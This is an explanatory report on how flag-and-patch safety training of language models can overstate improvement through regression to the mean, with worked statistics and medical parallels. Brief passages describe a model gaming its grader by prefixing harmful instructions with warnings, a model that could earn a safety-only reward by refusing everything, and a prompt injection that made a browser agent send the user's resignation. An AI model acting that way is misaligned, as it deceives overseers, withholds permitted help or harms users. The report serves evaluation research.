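# Why patching models on their worst flagged outputs can overstate safety improvement

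## What a flag-and-patch cycle does and what its result should tell us

Companies that train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, look for answers that break their safety rules and train the models to stop giving them. Much of this work runs in a cycle. A developer collects a model's answers, picks out the worst with an automatic classifier, trains the model further on those cases and tests it again. The developer then measures improvement by the drop between the two tests, but this drop can be much larger than the improvement users get.

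This report uses the following invented example throughout. A developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from those that users send and samples one answer to each. A classifier marks 200 of the answers unsafe, and we assume for now that it is always right. The developer supplies a safe answer for each of those 200 prompts, trains the model on them, and samples one new answer to each of the same 200 prompts. About 26 of the new answers are unsafe. Since 1 − 26/200 = 0.87, the developer reports an 87% reduction in unsafe answers.

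The true reduction was 30%. Users got unsafe answers to 2% of their prompts before the change and 1.4% after it, so a fresh sample of 10,000 prompts would produce about 140 unsafe answers instead of 200. The training did help, and nobody cheated or made an arithmetic error. The next section explains where the other 57 percentage points of the apparent reduction came from.

### The steps of the cycle

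A patch is a change a developer makes to a model to stop observed failures. It is usually fine-tuning, which means further training on a comparatively small set of examples.

The cycle starts with sampling. A language model computes probabilities for the next word and draws from them, so the same prompt can get a safe answer one time and an unsafe answer the next. Each prompt therefore has a failure rate, which is the probability that the model gives a truly unsafe answer to that prompt when sampled afresh. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) treats each answer to prompt *i* as the toss of a weighted coin that lands on failure with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. The chance of seeing no failure in *N* answers is then (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*N*</sup>. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass all of five tests about 77% of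 the time.

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, was given 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a set of risky requests. With five answers per prompt, 7.50% of the answers were unsafe and 771 prompts had failed at least once. With 150 answers per prompt, the share of unsafe answers was almost the same, at 7.54%, but 1,554 prompts had failed at least once. A shallow test can thus get the overall rate about right and still miss many of the prompts that can fail, which leaves the patch to be built from an incomplete list.

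A failure rate also depends on the settings used in the test. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that the small model Gemma 3n failed in about 5.5% of answers at temperature zero, the least random setting, and that the rate rose steadily with temperature. If a developer changes the temperature between the two tests, a change in the failure rate can't be attributed to the patch alone.

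Next, a flagging classifier, often another language model working from a written policy, scores each answer. Answers that reach a threshold count as unsafe, and the prompts behind them form the flagged set. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes tests of this kind, in which GPT-4 scored the severity of harm from 0 to 7 and Microsoft calculated the share of answers at or above a threshold, which was 1 for some harms and 3 for others.

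Evaluators also choose what counts as a failure, and that choice can change which model looks worse. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) tested 9,000 answers per model. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. The gap between them depends on whether gibberish counts as a safety failure.

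The next step is to write the responses the model should have given. Microsoft had GPT-4 write new responses for the open datasets in its training mix. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners supported its work, some by writing ideal replies to prompts about mental health.

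Fine-tuning on these cases can take several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the better answer word by word. Preference-based training gives it a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the scoring rule measured only safety, a model could score well by refusing everything. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes among its training options a rule that rewards any safe answer to a harmful request. When a request is harmless but looks harmful, the rule rewards an answer only if it is safe and fully does what the user asked.

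Last, the developer re-tests the patched model by having a grader, either a person or an automatic system, score its answers. In the running example, the grader is the classifier that did the flagging, and the test prompts are the flagged set. Both choices are convenient, but the developer could use a different grader or different prompts.

### The cycle in practice

Phi-3, a family of small models that Microsoft released in 2024, is an early and unusually clear documented case of a flag-and-patch cycle. Microsoft called its method a "break-fix" cycle. Staff assembled safety data, fine-tuned the model with supervised and then preference-based training, and ran automatic benchmarks to choose release candidates. An independent red team then attacked the candidates to find their faults, and the weaknesses it found guided the next round of training. After several rounds, Microsoft compared models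 with and without the safety training on prompts that the red team had used. The models with the training produced 75% less harmful content on average.

Microsoft warned in a caption that the percentages are inflated because the red team wrote its prompts to draw out harm. There is also some reason to doubt that a 75% fall would carry over to ordinary users' prompts, since the same red team had reported the risks that Microsoft's in-house training data was meant to fix. Still, Phi-3 differs from the running example in that people wrote its test prompts to be provocative, rather than pulling them from traffic because one answer had scored badly.

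OpenAI's account from October 2025 describes much the same loop for conversations about psychosis or mania, suicide and emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI defines the harm, starts measuring it, checks the definitions with outside experts, retrains the model and adjusts the product, then measures again. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a faster version for a browser agent, a model that reads web pages and acts on a user's behalf. OpenAI trained an attacking model to invent prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content that the agent will read. In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks on which the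 current agent fails.

By October 2026, Zheng and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai AI Laboratory, had also automated the choice of training method. Their system attacks the current model, keeps only the exchanges that ended in an unsafe response, and tries different ways of training on them. It tests each resulting model on validation prompts not used in training and adopts the one with the largest safety gain, provided it still follows instructions and does not refuse too much. So a developer can run a flag-and-patch cycle without grading the result on the patched cases.

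### Why developers patch the flagged cases

Failures are rare, and expert time is expensive. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A clinician who read 10,000 random messages would expect to find one such message, and the model may well have answered it properly. Failures are far more common in the running example, but a reviewer without a classifier would still have to read all 10,000 answers to find the 200 that need rewriting.

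Extra testing also finds more failures when it targets the prompts most likely to cause them. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the prompts on which Qwen had passed all five initial tests by predicted risk. The riskiest tenth contained 25.4% of the failures that deeper sampling later revealed, compared with the 10% expected in a random tenth.

Developers also cannot safely ignore rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds many cases in which a "safe" model is unlikely to give a harmful answer in any one sample but would still give one at the scale of real use. Microsoft reports that repeated rounds of flagging and patching dealt with many more risks than a single fine-tuning job typically can. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) makes the security argument that no one can guarantee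 a model is unbreakable, so the aim is to make breaking it take more effort than it is worth. It adds that a fix may introduce new risks, which is another reason to keep testing.

These are good reasons for choosing what to train on. None of them is a reason to measure the result on the same cases.

### What the number should estimate

An evaluation needs a target quantity, the number it is trying to estimate. For a safety patch the natural one is the change in the true failure rate on ordinary traffic, where ordinary traffic means a random sample of the prompts the model meets in use. Write *R*<sub>old</sub> for the average of the old model's failure rates over those prompts and *R*<sub>new</sub> for the patched model's average over the same prompts. The relative reduction is

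1 − *R*<sub>new</sub> / *R*<sub>old</sub>,

which in the example is 1 − 1.4/2.0, or 30%. This version of the number lets a developer predict harm, because expected incidents are simply the failure rate times the number of prompts. Over a million prompts the old model would give about 20,000 unsafe answers. Somebody who believed the 87% would plan for 2,600 after the patch. There would be about 14,000.

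A before-and-after figure may not measure the change in safety on ordinary traffic. The 87% is the change on the flagged prompts, where the starting rate of unsafe answers is 100% by construction because a prompt entered the set only by producing one. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions and its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, and calls for evaluators to state which they mean. Inferring the second from the first is reasonable when the benchmark questions represent that wider universe, but a flagged set does not represent ordinary traffic and was not chosen to do so.

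Another possible measure is the change in the number of answers the classifier flags. This matches the change in unsafe answers only if the classifier's mistakes stay in proportion before and after the patch. Mistakes are normal, and OpenAI notes that its system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of rare unsafe conversations.

Developers can also measure how a model's behavior under attack changes. Zheng and colleagues report that X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack they had kept out of training, succeeded against their four models 86.01% of the time on average before the process and 31.45% after. This change may be the right measure for a developer worried about determined attackers, but it does not show how often ordinary users meet unsafe answers, a rate that could fall by more or by less.

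Such measures can give very different estimates of a patch's effect. OpenAI estimated that after its October 2025 update, responses falling short of its standard in challenging mental-health conversations dropped by 65% in real traffic. On its automatic test, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that this test used cases earlier models had handled badly. Clinicians comparing answers to hard conversations found 39% fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o, an older model, so that figure also has a different baseline.

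Developers sometimes keep these measures separate. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses on long, deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and separately reports a check of everyday chats. The everyday check tested whether answer quality had declined, so it gives no failure rate for ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing as separate approaches, each with its own blind spots. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies and describes the broader problem that safety scores can improve while the property they stand for remains uncertain.

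### Three sources of overstatement

Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases picked for an extreme measurement to be less extreme when measured again, even without any intervention. Some of the 200 flagged prompts draw an unsafe answer nearly every time, but others do so only once in fifty tries, and the first test happened to catch that one. Most of the prompts in this second group will pass a retest whether or not the model has been patched. A simple before-and-after comparison counts all of those passes as effects of the patch.

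Fitting the grader means the model learns to produce what the classifier accepts, which may differ from what is safe. For instance, the model might put a warning in front of the same harmful instructions, and the classifier might accept the result. If the same classifier then grades the re-test, flags fall faster than unsafe answers do. For now, the running example excludes this problem by assuming the classifier never errs.

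Surface suppression is a change that stops a behaviour on prompts like the training cases but leaves it in place elsewhere. A model might learn to refuse a dangerous request in the wording it saw during fine-tuning but still answer it in another language or as one step in a longer task. The drop in the behaviour on familiar prompts is real and will hold up however often the developer repeats the test on them, but it doesn't show that the behaviour has become rarer on other prompts.

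## Measure how far flagged cases improve with no patch at all

Suppose the developer in the running example skips the fine-tuning and runs the 200 flagged prompts through the old model again. All 200 of the first answers were unsafe, but only about 37 of the new ones will be. The failure rate on the flagged set drops by 82% even though the model hasn't changed.

A null re-run samples the unpatched model again on the flagged set. It measures how much of a before-and-after drop comes from the choice of cases alone, and here it takes only 200 new answers.

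### Why most of the failures don't repeat

Let *p* be a prompt's failure rate and E[*p*] its average over ordinary traffic. A prompt enters the flagged set with probability *p*, so a prompt that fails half the time is 50 times as likely to get in as one that fails 1% of the time. But traffic may contain hundreds of 1% prompts for each 50% prompt, in which case the 1% prompts make up most of the flagged set.

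Out of *N* prompts, *N* × E[*p*] fail the first test on average. A fresh answer to the same prompt doesn't depend on the earlier answer, so the probability that a prompt fails twice running is *p* × *p*, and on average *N* × E[*p*²] prompts do so. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share of flagged prompts that fail again:

failure rate of flagged prompts on a fresh sample = E[*p*²] / E[*p*].

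This holds for any distribution of failure rates. Prompts that never fail add nothing to either average, so the amount of harmless traffic in the sample doesn't affect the ratio. The ratio depends on how failures are spread over the prompts that can fail. If each prompt either always fails or never does, then *p*² = *p*, the ratio is 1, and all 200 flagged prompts fail again, so there is no regression to the mean. If every prompt has the same 2% failure rate, the ratio is 0.02 and only 4 of the 200 fail again.

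The running example lies between these extremes. It assumes that *p* follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 4.9 the mean is 2%. About 77% of prompts then fail less than once in a hundred tries, and about 6% fail more than once in ten. For any Beta distribution the ratio works out as

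E[*p*²] / E[*p*] = (*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1) = 1.1/6 = 18.3%,

and 18.3% of 200 is about 37. Of the 200 flagged prompts, about 72 have a true failure rate below 10%, and only about 8 fail more than half the time.

If the developer re-ran all 10,000 prompts, new failures on other prompts would offset the drop in the flagged set. The total would again be about 200 unsafe answers, 37 from the flagged set and 163 from prompts that passed the first time.

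Now add the patch, which cuts every *p* by 30%. The flagged set yields 0.7 × 36.7, or about 26 unsafe answers, which is the developer's 87% reduction. Of the 174 failures that disappeared, 163 would have disappeared anyway and the patch removed 11. In general, if a patch cuts every failure rate by a fraction *d* and the null re-run gives a failure rate of *k*, the before-and-after comparison shows a reduction of 1 − (1 − *d*)*k*. That exceeds the true reduction by

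(1 − *d*)(1 − *k*) = 0.7 × 0.817 = 0.57,

which accounts for the 57 percentage points in the running example. A useless patch would have scored 82%. Even a patch that made every failure rate half as high again would have shown a reduction of more than 70%.

### How the selection rule changes the result

A developer can ask for more evidence before flagging a prompt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result that covers this case. If failure rates across prompts follow a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, then after *k* failures in *n* tries, the plausible values of a prompt's failure rate follow a Beta distribution with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*. Its mean, the expected failure rate on the next try, is (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). With *a* = 0.1 and *b*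 = 4.9, two failures in two tries give 2.1/7, or 30%.

The table applies several selection rules to the 10,000 prompts of the running example.

| A prompt counts as flagged if it | Prompts flagged | Failure rate in the selecting test | Failure rate in a null re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails on its only answer | 200 | 100% | 18.3% |
| fails at least once in five answers | 724 | 27.6% | 14.8% |
| fails on both of two answers | 37 | 100% | 30.0% |
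| fails on all five of five answers | 2 | 100% | 51.0% |

Stricter flagging rules reduce the regression but leave very few prompts to patch. Even on the two prompts that failed all five times, the model would give a safe answer about half the time. Flagging any prompt with at least one failure in five answers finds many more prompts, which is useful for training, but most of the added prompts fail rarely. With no patch, the flagged prompts' failure rate falls from 27.6% to 14.8%, an apparent reduction of 46%. This is smaller than the 82% reduction because the test used to select the prompts already included many of their safe answers.

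### When the classifier gives a score

Some classifiers grade severity on a scale, and the developer patches everything above a cut-off. Health-care evaluators have met the same problem with medical costs. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, followed chronically ill members of a health plan for two years in which they had no programme for their conditions. The costliest fifth of patients in the first year averaged roughly $20,000 to $27,000, depending on the disease, but only about $7,000 to $10,000 in the second. Had the plan enrolled them in a cost-saving programme between the two years, evaluators comparing costs before and after would have credited it with the whole fall. The cheapest fifth, who had cost less than $300 each in the first year, rose to between $4,700 and $8,000. Similarly, prompts that passed a first test supply most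 of the failures in a second.

If scores follow a normal distribution, a formula gives the size of the fall. Let μ be the average score over all cases and σ² the total variance. Part of that variance, γ², is within-case variance, meaning the spread between repeated measurements of one case. The rest reflects lasting differences between cases, and its share of the total, ρ = 1 − γ²/σ², equals the correlation between two measurements of the same case. For cases selected above a cut-off κ,

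expected fall with no intervention = *C*γ²/σ = *C*σ(1 − ρ),

where *C* is the average distance of the selected cases above μ, in units of σ. To get *C*, compute *z* = (κ − μ)/σ and divide the height of the standard normal curve at *z* by the area to the right of *z*.

Linden's simulation used a mean cost of $5,000, a standard deviation of $1,350 and a cut-off of about $6,136, which selects the top fifth. Here *z* is 0.84 and *C* is 1.40. With ρ = 0.5, the expected fall is 1.40 × 1,350 × 0.5 = $945, and the simulated patients' costs fell by the same amount. Averaging several measurements before selecting reduces the expected fall, because it divides γ² by the number of measurements. Selecting the top fifth on the average of two measurements would reduce it to about $546.

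But harm scores are unlikely to follow a normal curve. On a scale from 0 to 7, like the one Microsoft used for Phi-3, most answers from a reasonably safe model will score 0. Linden found that the formula can be badly wrong on skewed data. In a control group of 118 people who received no health coaching, the 34 with the worst physical-health scores improved by 8.28 points in three months, compared with the 3.38 points the formula predicted. A developer who can still sample the old model should therefore measure the regression directly and keep the formula as a rough check.

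Regression itself doesn't require a normal curve. Whenever two measurements correlate less than perfectly, cases that are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other, and the correlation determines by how much. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, explains this for psychology experiments that keep only participants who scored at or below chance on a test of awareness.

### Corrections for a baseline that is too high

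Statisticians have several ways to correct a before-and-after comparison once the data are collected. In *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, Bouka, Pagkalidou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 methods papers from health research and sorted the remedies for regression to the mean into six classes. One class, shrinkage formulas, moves each first measurement towards the population average before comparing it with the second. The adjustment is larger when the two measurements are less correlated.

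Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, give the basic equation. If nothing changes between two measurements, a case whose first score was *y* has an expected second score of

μ + ρ(*y* − μ).

The equation also works for flagged prompts if unsafe answers count as 1 and safe ones as 0. In the running example, ρ is 1/6, so the corrected baseline is 0.02 + (1/6) × 0.98 = 18.3%, the same as the null re-run. Compared with that baseline, the patched model's 26 failures are a 30% reduction. The same idea helps with live incident counts when the old model is no longer available.

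Blomqvist's correction addresses a different mistake, concluding that a patch worked best on the worst prompts. Noise alone makes the cases with the highest first scores fall furthest. The review by Bouka and colleagues lists the correction among the methods for separating a real link between starting level and improvement from this artefact. Corrections of this type estimate the noise from repeated measurements and remove its effect from the slope that relates the second result to the first. In the running example, with the old model in both tests, that slope is 1/6 when it should be 1, so the prompts that failed the first time seem to have improved dramatically. Dividing by ρ corrects it to 1. With the patched model in the second test, the slope is 0.7/6, and dividing by ρ gives 0.7, a 30% cut at every level of risk. Oldham's method, which the review also covers, compares the change with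 the average of the two measurements rather than the first alone.

For graded scores, there is also a significance test by Mee and Chua. It fits a line that predicts the second score from the first, then tests whether a case that started at the population average would have changed. Ostermann and colleagues apply it to eight students who failed a diploma test, took a refresher course and sat an equivalent test. Their average rose from 57.4 to 60.4. An ordinary before-and-after test gives a one-sided *p*-value of 0.043, which many people would accept as evidence that the course worked. With a population average of 75, Mee and Chua's test gives 0.16. The test is weak when every case comes from one extreme, and it can't work on a set of yes/no flags because all the first scores are identical.

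These remedies are old, but researchers seldom apply them. Of the 102 applied health studies that Bouka and colleagues examined, only two explicitly tried to deal with regression to the mean.

### How much verdicts vary on real models

The 18.3% comes from an invented distribution, so a developer needs to know how unstable real failures are. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, got more than one label across the 20 answers.

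Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label, though some of those changes were only between refusal and partial help. The figure drops to 17.8% if partial help counts as unsafe and to 11.4% if it counts as safe, so many prompts still change label when the only options are safe and unsafe.

Larsen also checked how often a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B got the same label as the majority of five answers at the same temperature. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar effect of temperature on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. In comparisons between pairs of models, most of the noise came from differences between questions at temperature 0.2 and from chance in the answers at 0.8, though the total hardly changed. A null re-run at temperature zero would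 therefore miss much of the regression that occurs at the settings users get.

Even when agreement is 90% or more, most flagged failures can disappear on a re-run, because agreement is averaged over all prompts and the model reliably refuses most of them. In the running example, a single answer matches the prompt's more common outcome 98% of the time, yet four out of five flagged failures disappear on a re-run, because nearly all the disagreement falls on the few prompts that happened to fail.

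The repeated tests of Qwen 2.5 7B described earlier allow a rough estimate of the null figure. A Beta distribution that matches both the overall failure rate and the number of prompts that failed at least once in the five-answer results has *a* + *b* of about 0.59. It predicts that about 1,450 prompts would fail at least once in 150 answers, reasonably close to the actual 1,554. It also implies that about 66% of prompts flagged on a single answer would fail again, so a flagged set from that test would seem to improve by about a third with no patch, far less than the 82% in the running example. Those prompts were all risky requests, and some of them probably drew an unsafe answer nearly every time. The figure for another model and another source of prompts could be well above or below either number, which is the reason to measure it.

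The improvement without a patch may also vary by type of harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of copyright requests were unstable on Llama 3.1 8B, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable. All four models are small by current standards, and Larsen notes that larger ones may behave differently, so the null figure from a small model can't be relied on for a frontier system.

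### Chance in the answers and chance in the grading

A flag can disappear on a re-run because the model wrote a different answer or because the judge scored an equivalent answer differently. Larsen separated the two by looking at prompts where all five answers at temperature zero were identical to the last character. Any difference in their labels comes from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama, but to 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. Judge noise alone therefore caused at least 9 of the 81 label changes among Qwen prompts at temperature zero. Larsen left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to the noise.

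Even a little of this noise matters when real failures are rare. If a grader marks a random 0.5% of safe answers unsafe, it adds about 49 false flags to the 200 true ones in the running example. Grading the same text a second time would remove nearly all 49.

*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images as well as text, offers some counterevidence. Its judge scored identical outputs three times, and the average scores barely changed for most models. This supports using the judge to compare averages, but flagged sets depend on individual verdicts, which can flip in both directions without changing the average.

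Changing the judge between tests causes a larger problem. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the same judge model and varied only its instructions, across 400 harmful requests and six tested models. The share of answers judged harmful moved by up to 24.2 percentage points, and by up to 20.1 points when only the surface wording of the instructions changed. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined 141 answers that larger models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, gave to safety prompts. The choice of judge and its interactions with the answers and the instructions accounted for about 73% of the variance in the overall safety score. A developer should therefore freeze the judge model, its instructions and its settings before flagging anything, and keep them unchanged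 through the null re-run.

### Chance in the wording

A flagged prompt is also only one wording of a request, and another wording might never have failed. Researchers reworded a published test scenario, in which a model is pressured to trade on inside information, in 200 ways that kept its meaning. They ran each version 100 times per model. Llama 3.3 went along with the trade in more than 85% of runs on the published wording and in about 1% of runs on much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in every run. Rewordings about as long as the original also had elevated failure rates on some models, so length may explain part of the gap.

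A developer who tests a patch on paraphrases of the flagged prompts needs a null re-run on those same paraphrases. Let *m* be a request's average failure rate over all the ways users might word it. A fresh wording of a flagged request then fails at a rate of E[*m*²]/E[*p*]. This is lower than the original prompts' rate of E[*p*²]/E[*p*] whenever wording makes a difference, because flagging tends to select wordings that fail more often. If wording accounted for half the variance of *p* in the running example, the old model would fail on about 20 of 200 paraphrases, compared with 37 of the 200 originals.

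### How to run it

The first step is to score the original 200 unsafe answers again with the frozen grader, without generating anything new. The flags that disappear at this stage are due to noise in the grading.

The next step is to sample new answers from the old model, with the same temperature, system instructions and conversation history as in the first test. Any fixed random seed or cache should be turned off, since a re-run that returns the stored answers will show no regression to the mean. The new failure rate should exclude the original answer. In the running example, pooling it with nine new answers would give 26.5% instead of the correct 18.3%.

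The number of fresh answers each prompt needs depends on the precision required. The table gives the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) for the 18.3% in the running example. The third column includes only random variation in the answers to these 200 prompts. The last column also includes random variation in which prompts the first test flagged.

| Fresh answers per prompt | Total answers | Standard error for these 200 prompts | Standard error for any 200 prompts flagged this way |
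|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |

One fresh answer per prompt from the old model is enough to show that most of an 87% drop is regression to the mean. Judging the patch takes more, because a single re-run of the old model could easily give from 26 to 47 failures, and the patched model's 26 is at the edge of that range. Ten answers per prompt is a sensible default, since further repeats help less and less. After that, enlarging the flagged set improves the last column more than adding answers does.

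Messing's results also favour new questions over repeated ones when the aim is a precise average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same number of calls mainly on new questions. But one answer per prompt isn't enough to estimate the spread of *p*.

A developer may want that spread for ordinary traffic as a whole, for instance to predict the null figure under a different selection rule. This takes a random sample of prompts with *K* answers each, where *K* is at least 2. If a prompt fails *x* times, the estimate of its *p*² is

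*x*(*x* − 1) / (*K*(*K* − 1)),

the share of pairs of answers in which both failed. Average this over all prompts and divide by the overall failure rate to get E[*p*²]/E[*p*]. With five answers, a prompt that failed once contributes 0, one that failed twice contributes 0.1, and one that failed every time contributes 1.

Squaring each observed rate, *x*/*K*, and averaging the squares is a shortcut that wrongly counts chance variation as lasting differences between prompts. With five answers per prompt, it would put the null figure in the running example at 34.7%, nearly double the true value. Wang uses the pairs formula for the same purpose and shows that a correction is essential when *K* is small, because adding more prompts doesn't reduce the bias.

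The developer can instead fit a Beta distribution and use it to compute the null figure for any rule in the earlier table. Feng and colleagues recommend fitting it to the raw failure counts, because a fit to the observed rates treats them as exact. In their simulations with 159 prompts, ten answers per prompt gave much better estimates than five, and 50 did almost as well as 1,000. They warn that the fitted values apply only to the prompts and testing set-up used. Wang found that Beta distributions fit well on tests of correctness, but they may not fit safety failures as well. The pairs formula doesn't assume a Beta distribution.

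When failures are rare, re-running only the flagged prompts is usually the most efficient option. A prompt that passed the first test can't fail both times, so running the other 9,800 prompts again wouldn't change the count of double failures. The 200 new answers to the flagged prompts therefore give as much information about E[*p*²] as a second pass over all 10,000.

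## Compare with the old model re-run and with cases kept out of training

A null re-run gives the failure rate that flagged prompts would show without a patch. To measure the patch's effect, the developer has to compare the patched model's failure rate with that one. A well-documented case in medicine shows how much such a comparison can change a conclusion.

The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers, in New Jersey, ran a programme for people who were repeatedly admitted to hospital. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients after they went home, accompanied them to doctors' appointments and helped them apply for benefits. Versions of the programme had spread to other cities with federal funding. The evidence for it was a before-and-after comparison of spending for 36 patients and one comparison of 149 patients with similar people outside the programme.

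Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, tested the programme in a randomised trial. Patients were eligible if they were in hospital, had at least one other admission in the previous six months, and had at least two chronic conditions. They also needed at least two further difficulties from a list that included homelessness and active drug use. Recruiters enrolled 800 people at the bedside, and about half were randomly assigned to the programme and half to usual care. The researchers matched 782 of them to hospital records.

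Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the control group were readmitted to hospital. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and earlier admissions, the programme group's readmission rate was 0.82 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 points lower to 7.6 points higher. A small benefit is still possible, but the programme fell far short of what its supporters had hoped.

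The share of programme patients with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but it fell by about as much in the control group. Without that group, the programme would have looked very effective. The entry rule explains the fall, because it required an earlier admission and so put the starting rate at essentially 100%, as selecting only flagged outputs does. In both groups, admissions climbed steeply in the months before enrolment and dropped straight afterwards. The before-and-after result also depended on which earlier period the researchers chose. Compared with the period 12 to 18 months before enrolment, the probability of an admission rose by 29 percentage points.

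*Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023) later found fewer readmissions at 30 and 90 days among patients who participated more in the programme. This result is harder to interpret than the comparison of the two randomised groups, because people who keep appointments may differ in other ways that affect their health.

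### What is different about a model

A developer who has kept the old weights can run the old and patched models on the same prompts in the same afternoon, so each prompt serves as its own control. The Camden trial couldn't do this with patients, because no one can both join a programme and stay out of it over the same six months. It needed hundreds of people to even out the differences between individuals.

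Medical researchers come closest to this in crossover trials, where each patient gets the treatment and the control in turn. In *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe two ways crossover trials of pain relief can go wrong. The treatment's effects may carry over into the control period, or the patient may start the first period in a flare-up that would have passed anyway. Neither problem arises with two separate copies of a model, each starting from a fresh conversation.

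The two runs should happen together because other things change over time, including the grader, the system instructions and the software around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns readers not to treat scores from earlier cards as directly comparable, because OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets change. It adds that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models. So a stored score for the old model is a poor control, even if it was accurate when the developer recorded it.

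An untreated control group is harder to set up for models than for patients. Camden's control patients got no visits from the programme, but a patch changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine all its answers, so it can also change the answers to prompts that the developer left out of the training data.

Suppose the developer in the running example trains on 100 of the 200 flagged prompts and keeps the other 100 out. The patch cuts every failure rate by 30%, so the rate in each half falls from 18.3% to 12.8%. An evaluator who used the held-out half as an untreated control group would find no difference between the two drops and wrongly conclude that the patch had no effect.

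There are four comparisons worth making, and they answer different questions.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Old model re-run against patched model, on the same prompts | The total effect of the new weights on those prompts |
| Trained-on against held-out flagged cases | How far the effect depends on having trained on the case |
| Patched model against a sham patch | The effect of the safety data, apart from the effect of fine-tuning on anything at all |
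| Several training runs of the same patch | How far the result depends on chance in training |

### The old model against the patched model

The comparison uses one fresh answer from each model to each of the 200 flagged prompts. The counts below are invented, but they are roughly what the running example would give.

| | Patched model safe | Patched model unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model safe** | 145 | 18 | 163 |
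| **Old model unsafe** | 29 | 8 | 37 |
| **Total** | 174 | 26 | 200 |

Both models passed 145 of the prompts and both failed 8, so only the 47 prompts on which they differ provide evidence about which is safer. If the models were equally safe, each of the 47 would be as likely to go one way as the other. By McNemar's test, the standard method for such tables, chance alone would then give a split at least as uneven as 29 to 18 about 14% of the time.

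The estimated improvement is (29 − 18)/200, or 5.5 percentage points. Writing *b* for the 29, *c* for the 18 and *n* for the 200, its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = 3.4 points,

which gives a 95% interval from 1.2 points worse to 12.2 points better. The patch really did cut failures by 30%, but one answer per prompt isn't enough to establish it.

A developer could use the same table to overstate the patch's effect by reporting that it fixed 78% of the failures, since the patched model passed 29 of the 37 prompts that the old model failed. But those 37 prompts were selected because the old model failed them, and the old model would pass about 26 of them if run again. The 78% figure also leaves out the 18 prompts that the old model passed and the patched model failed.

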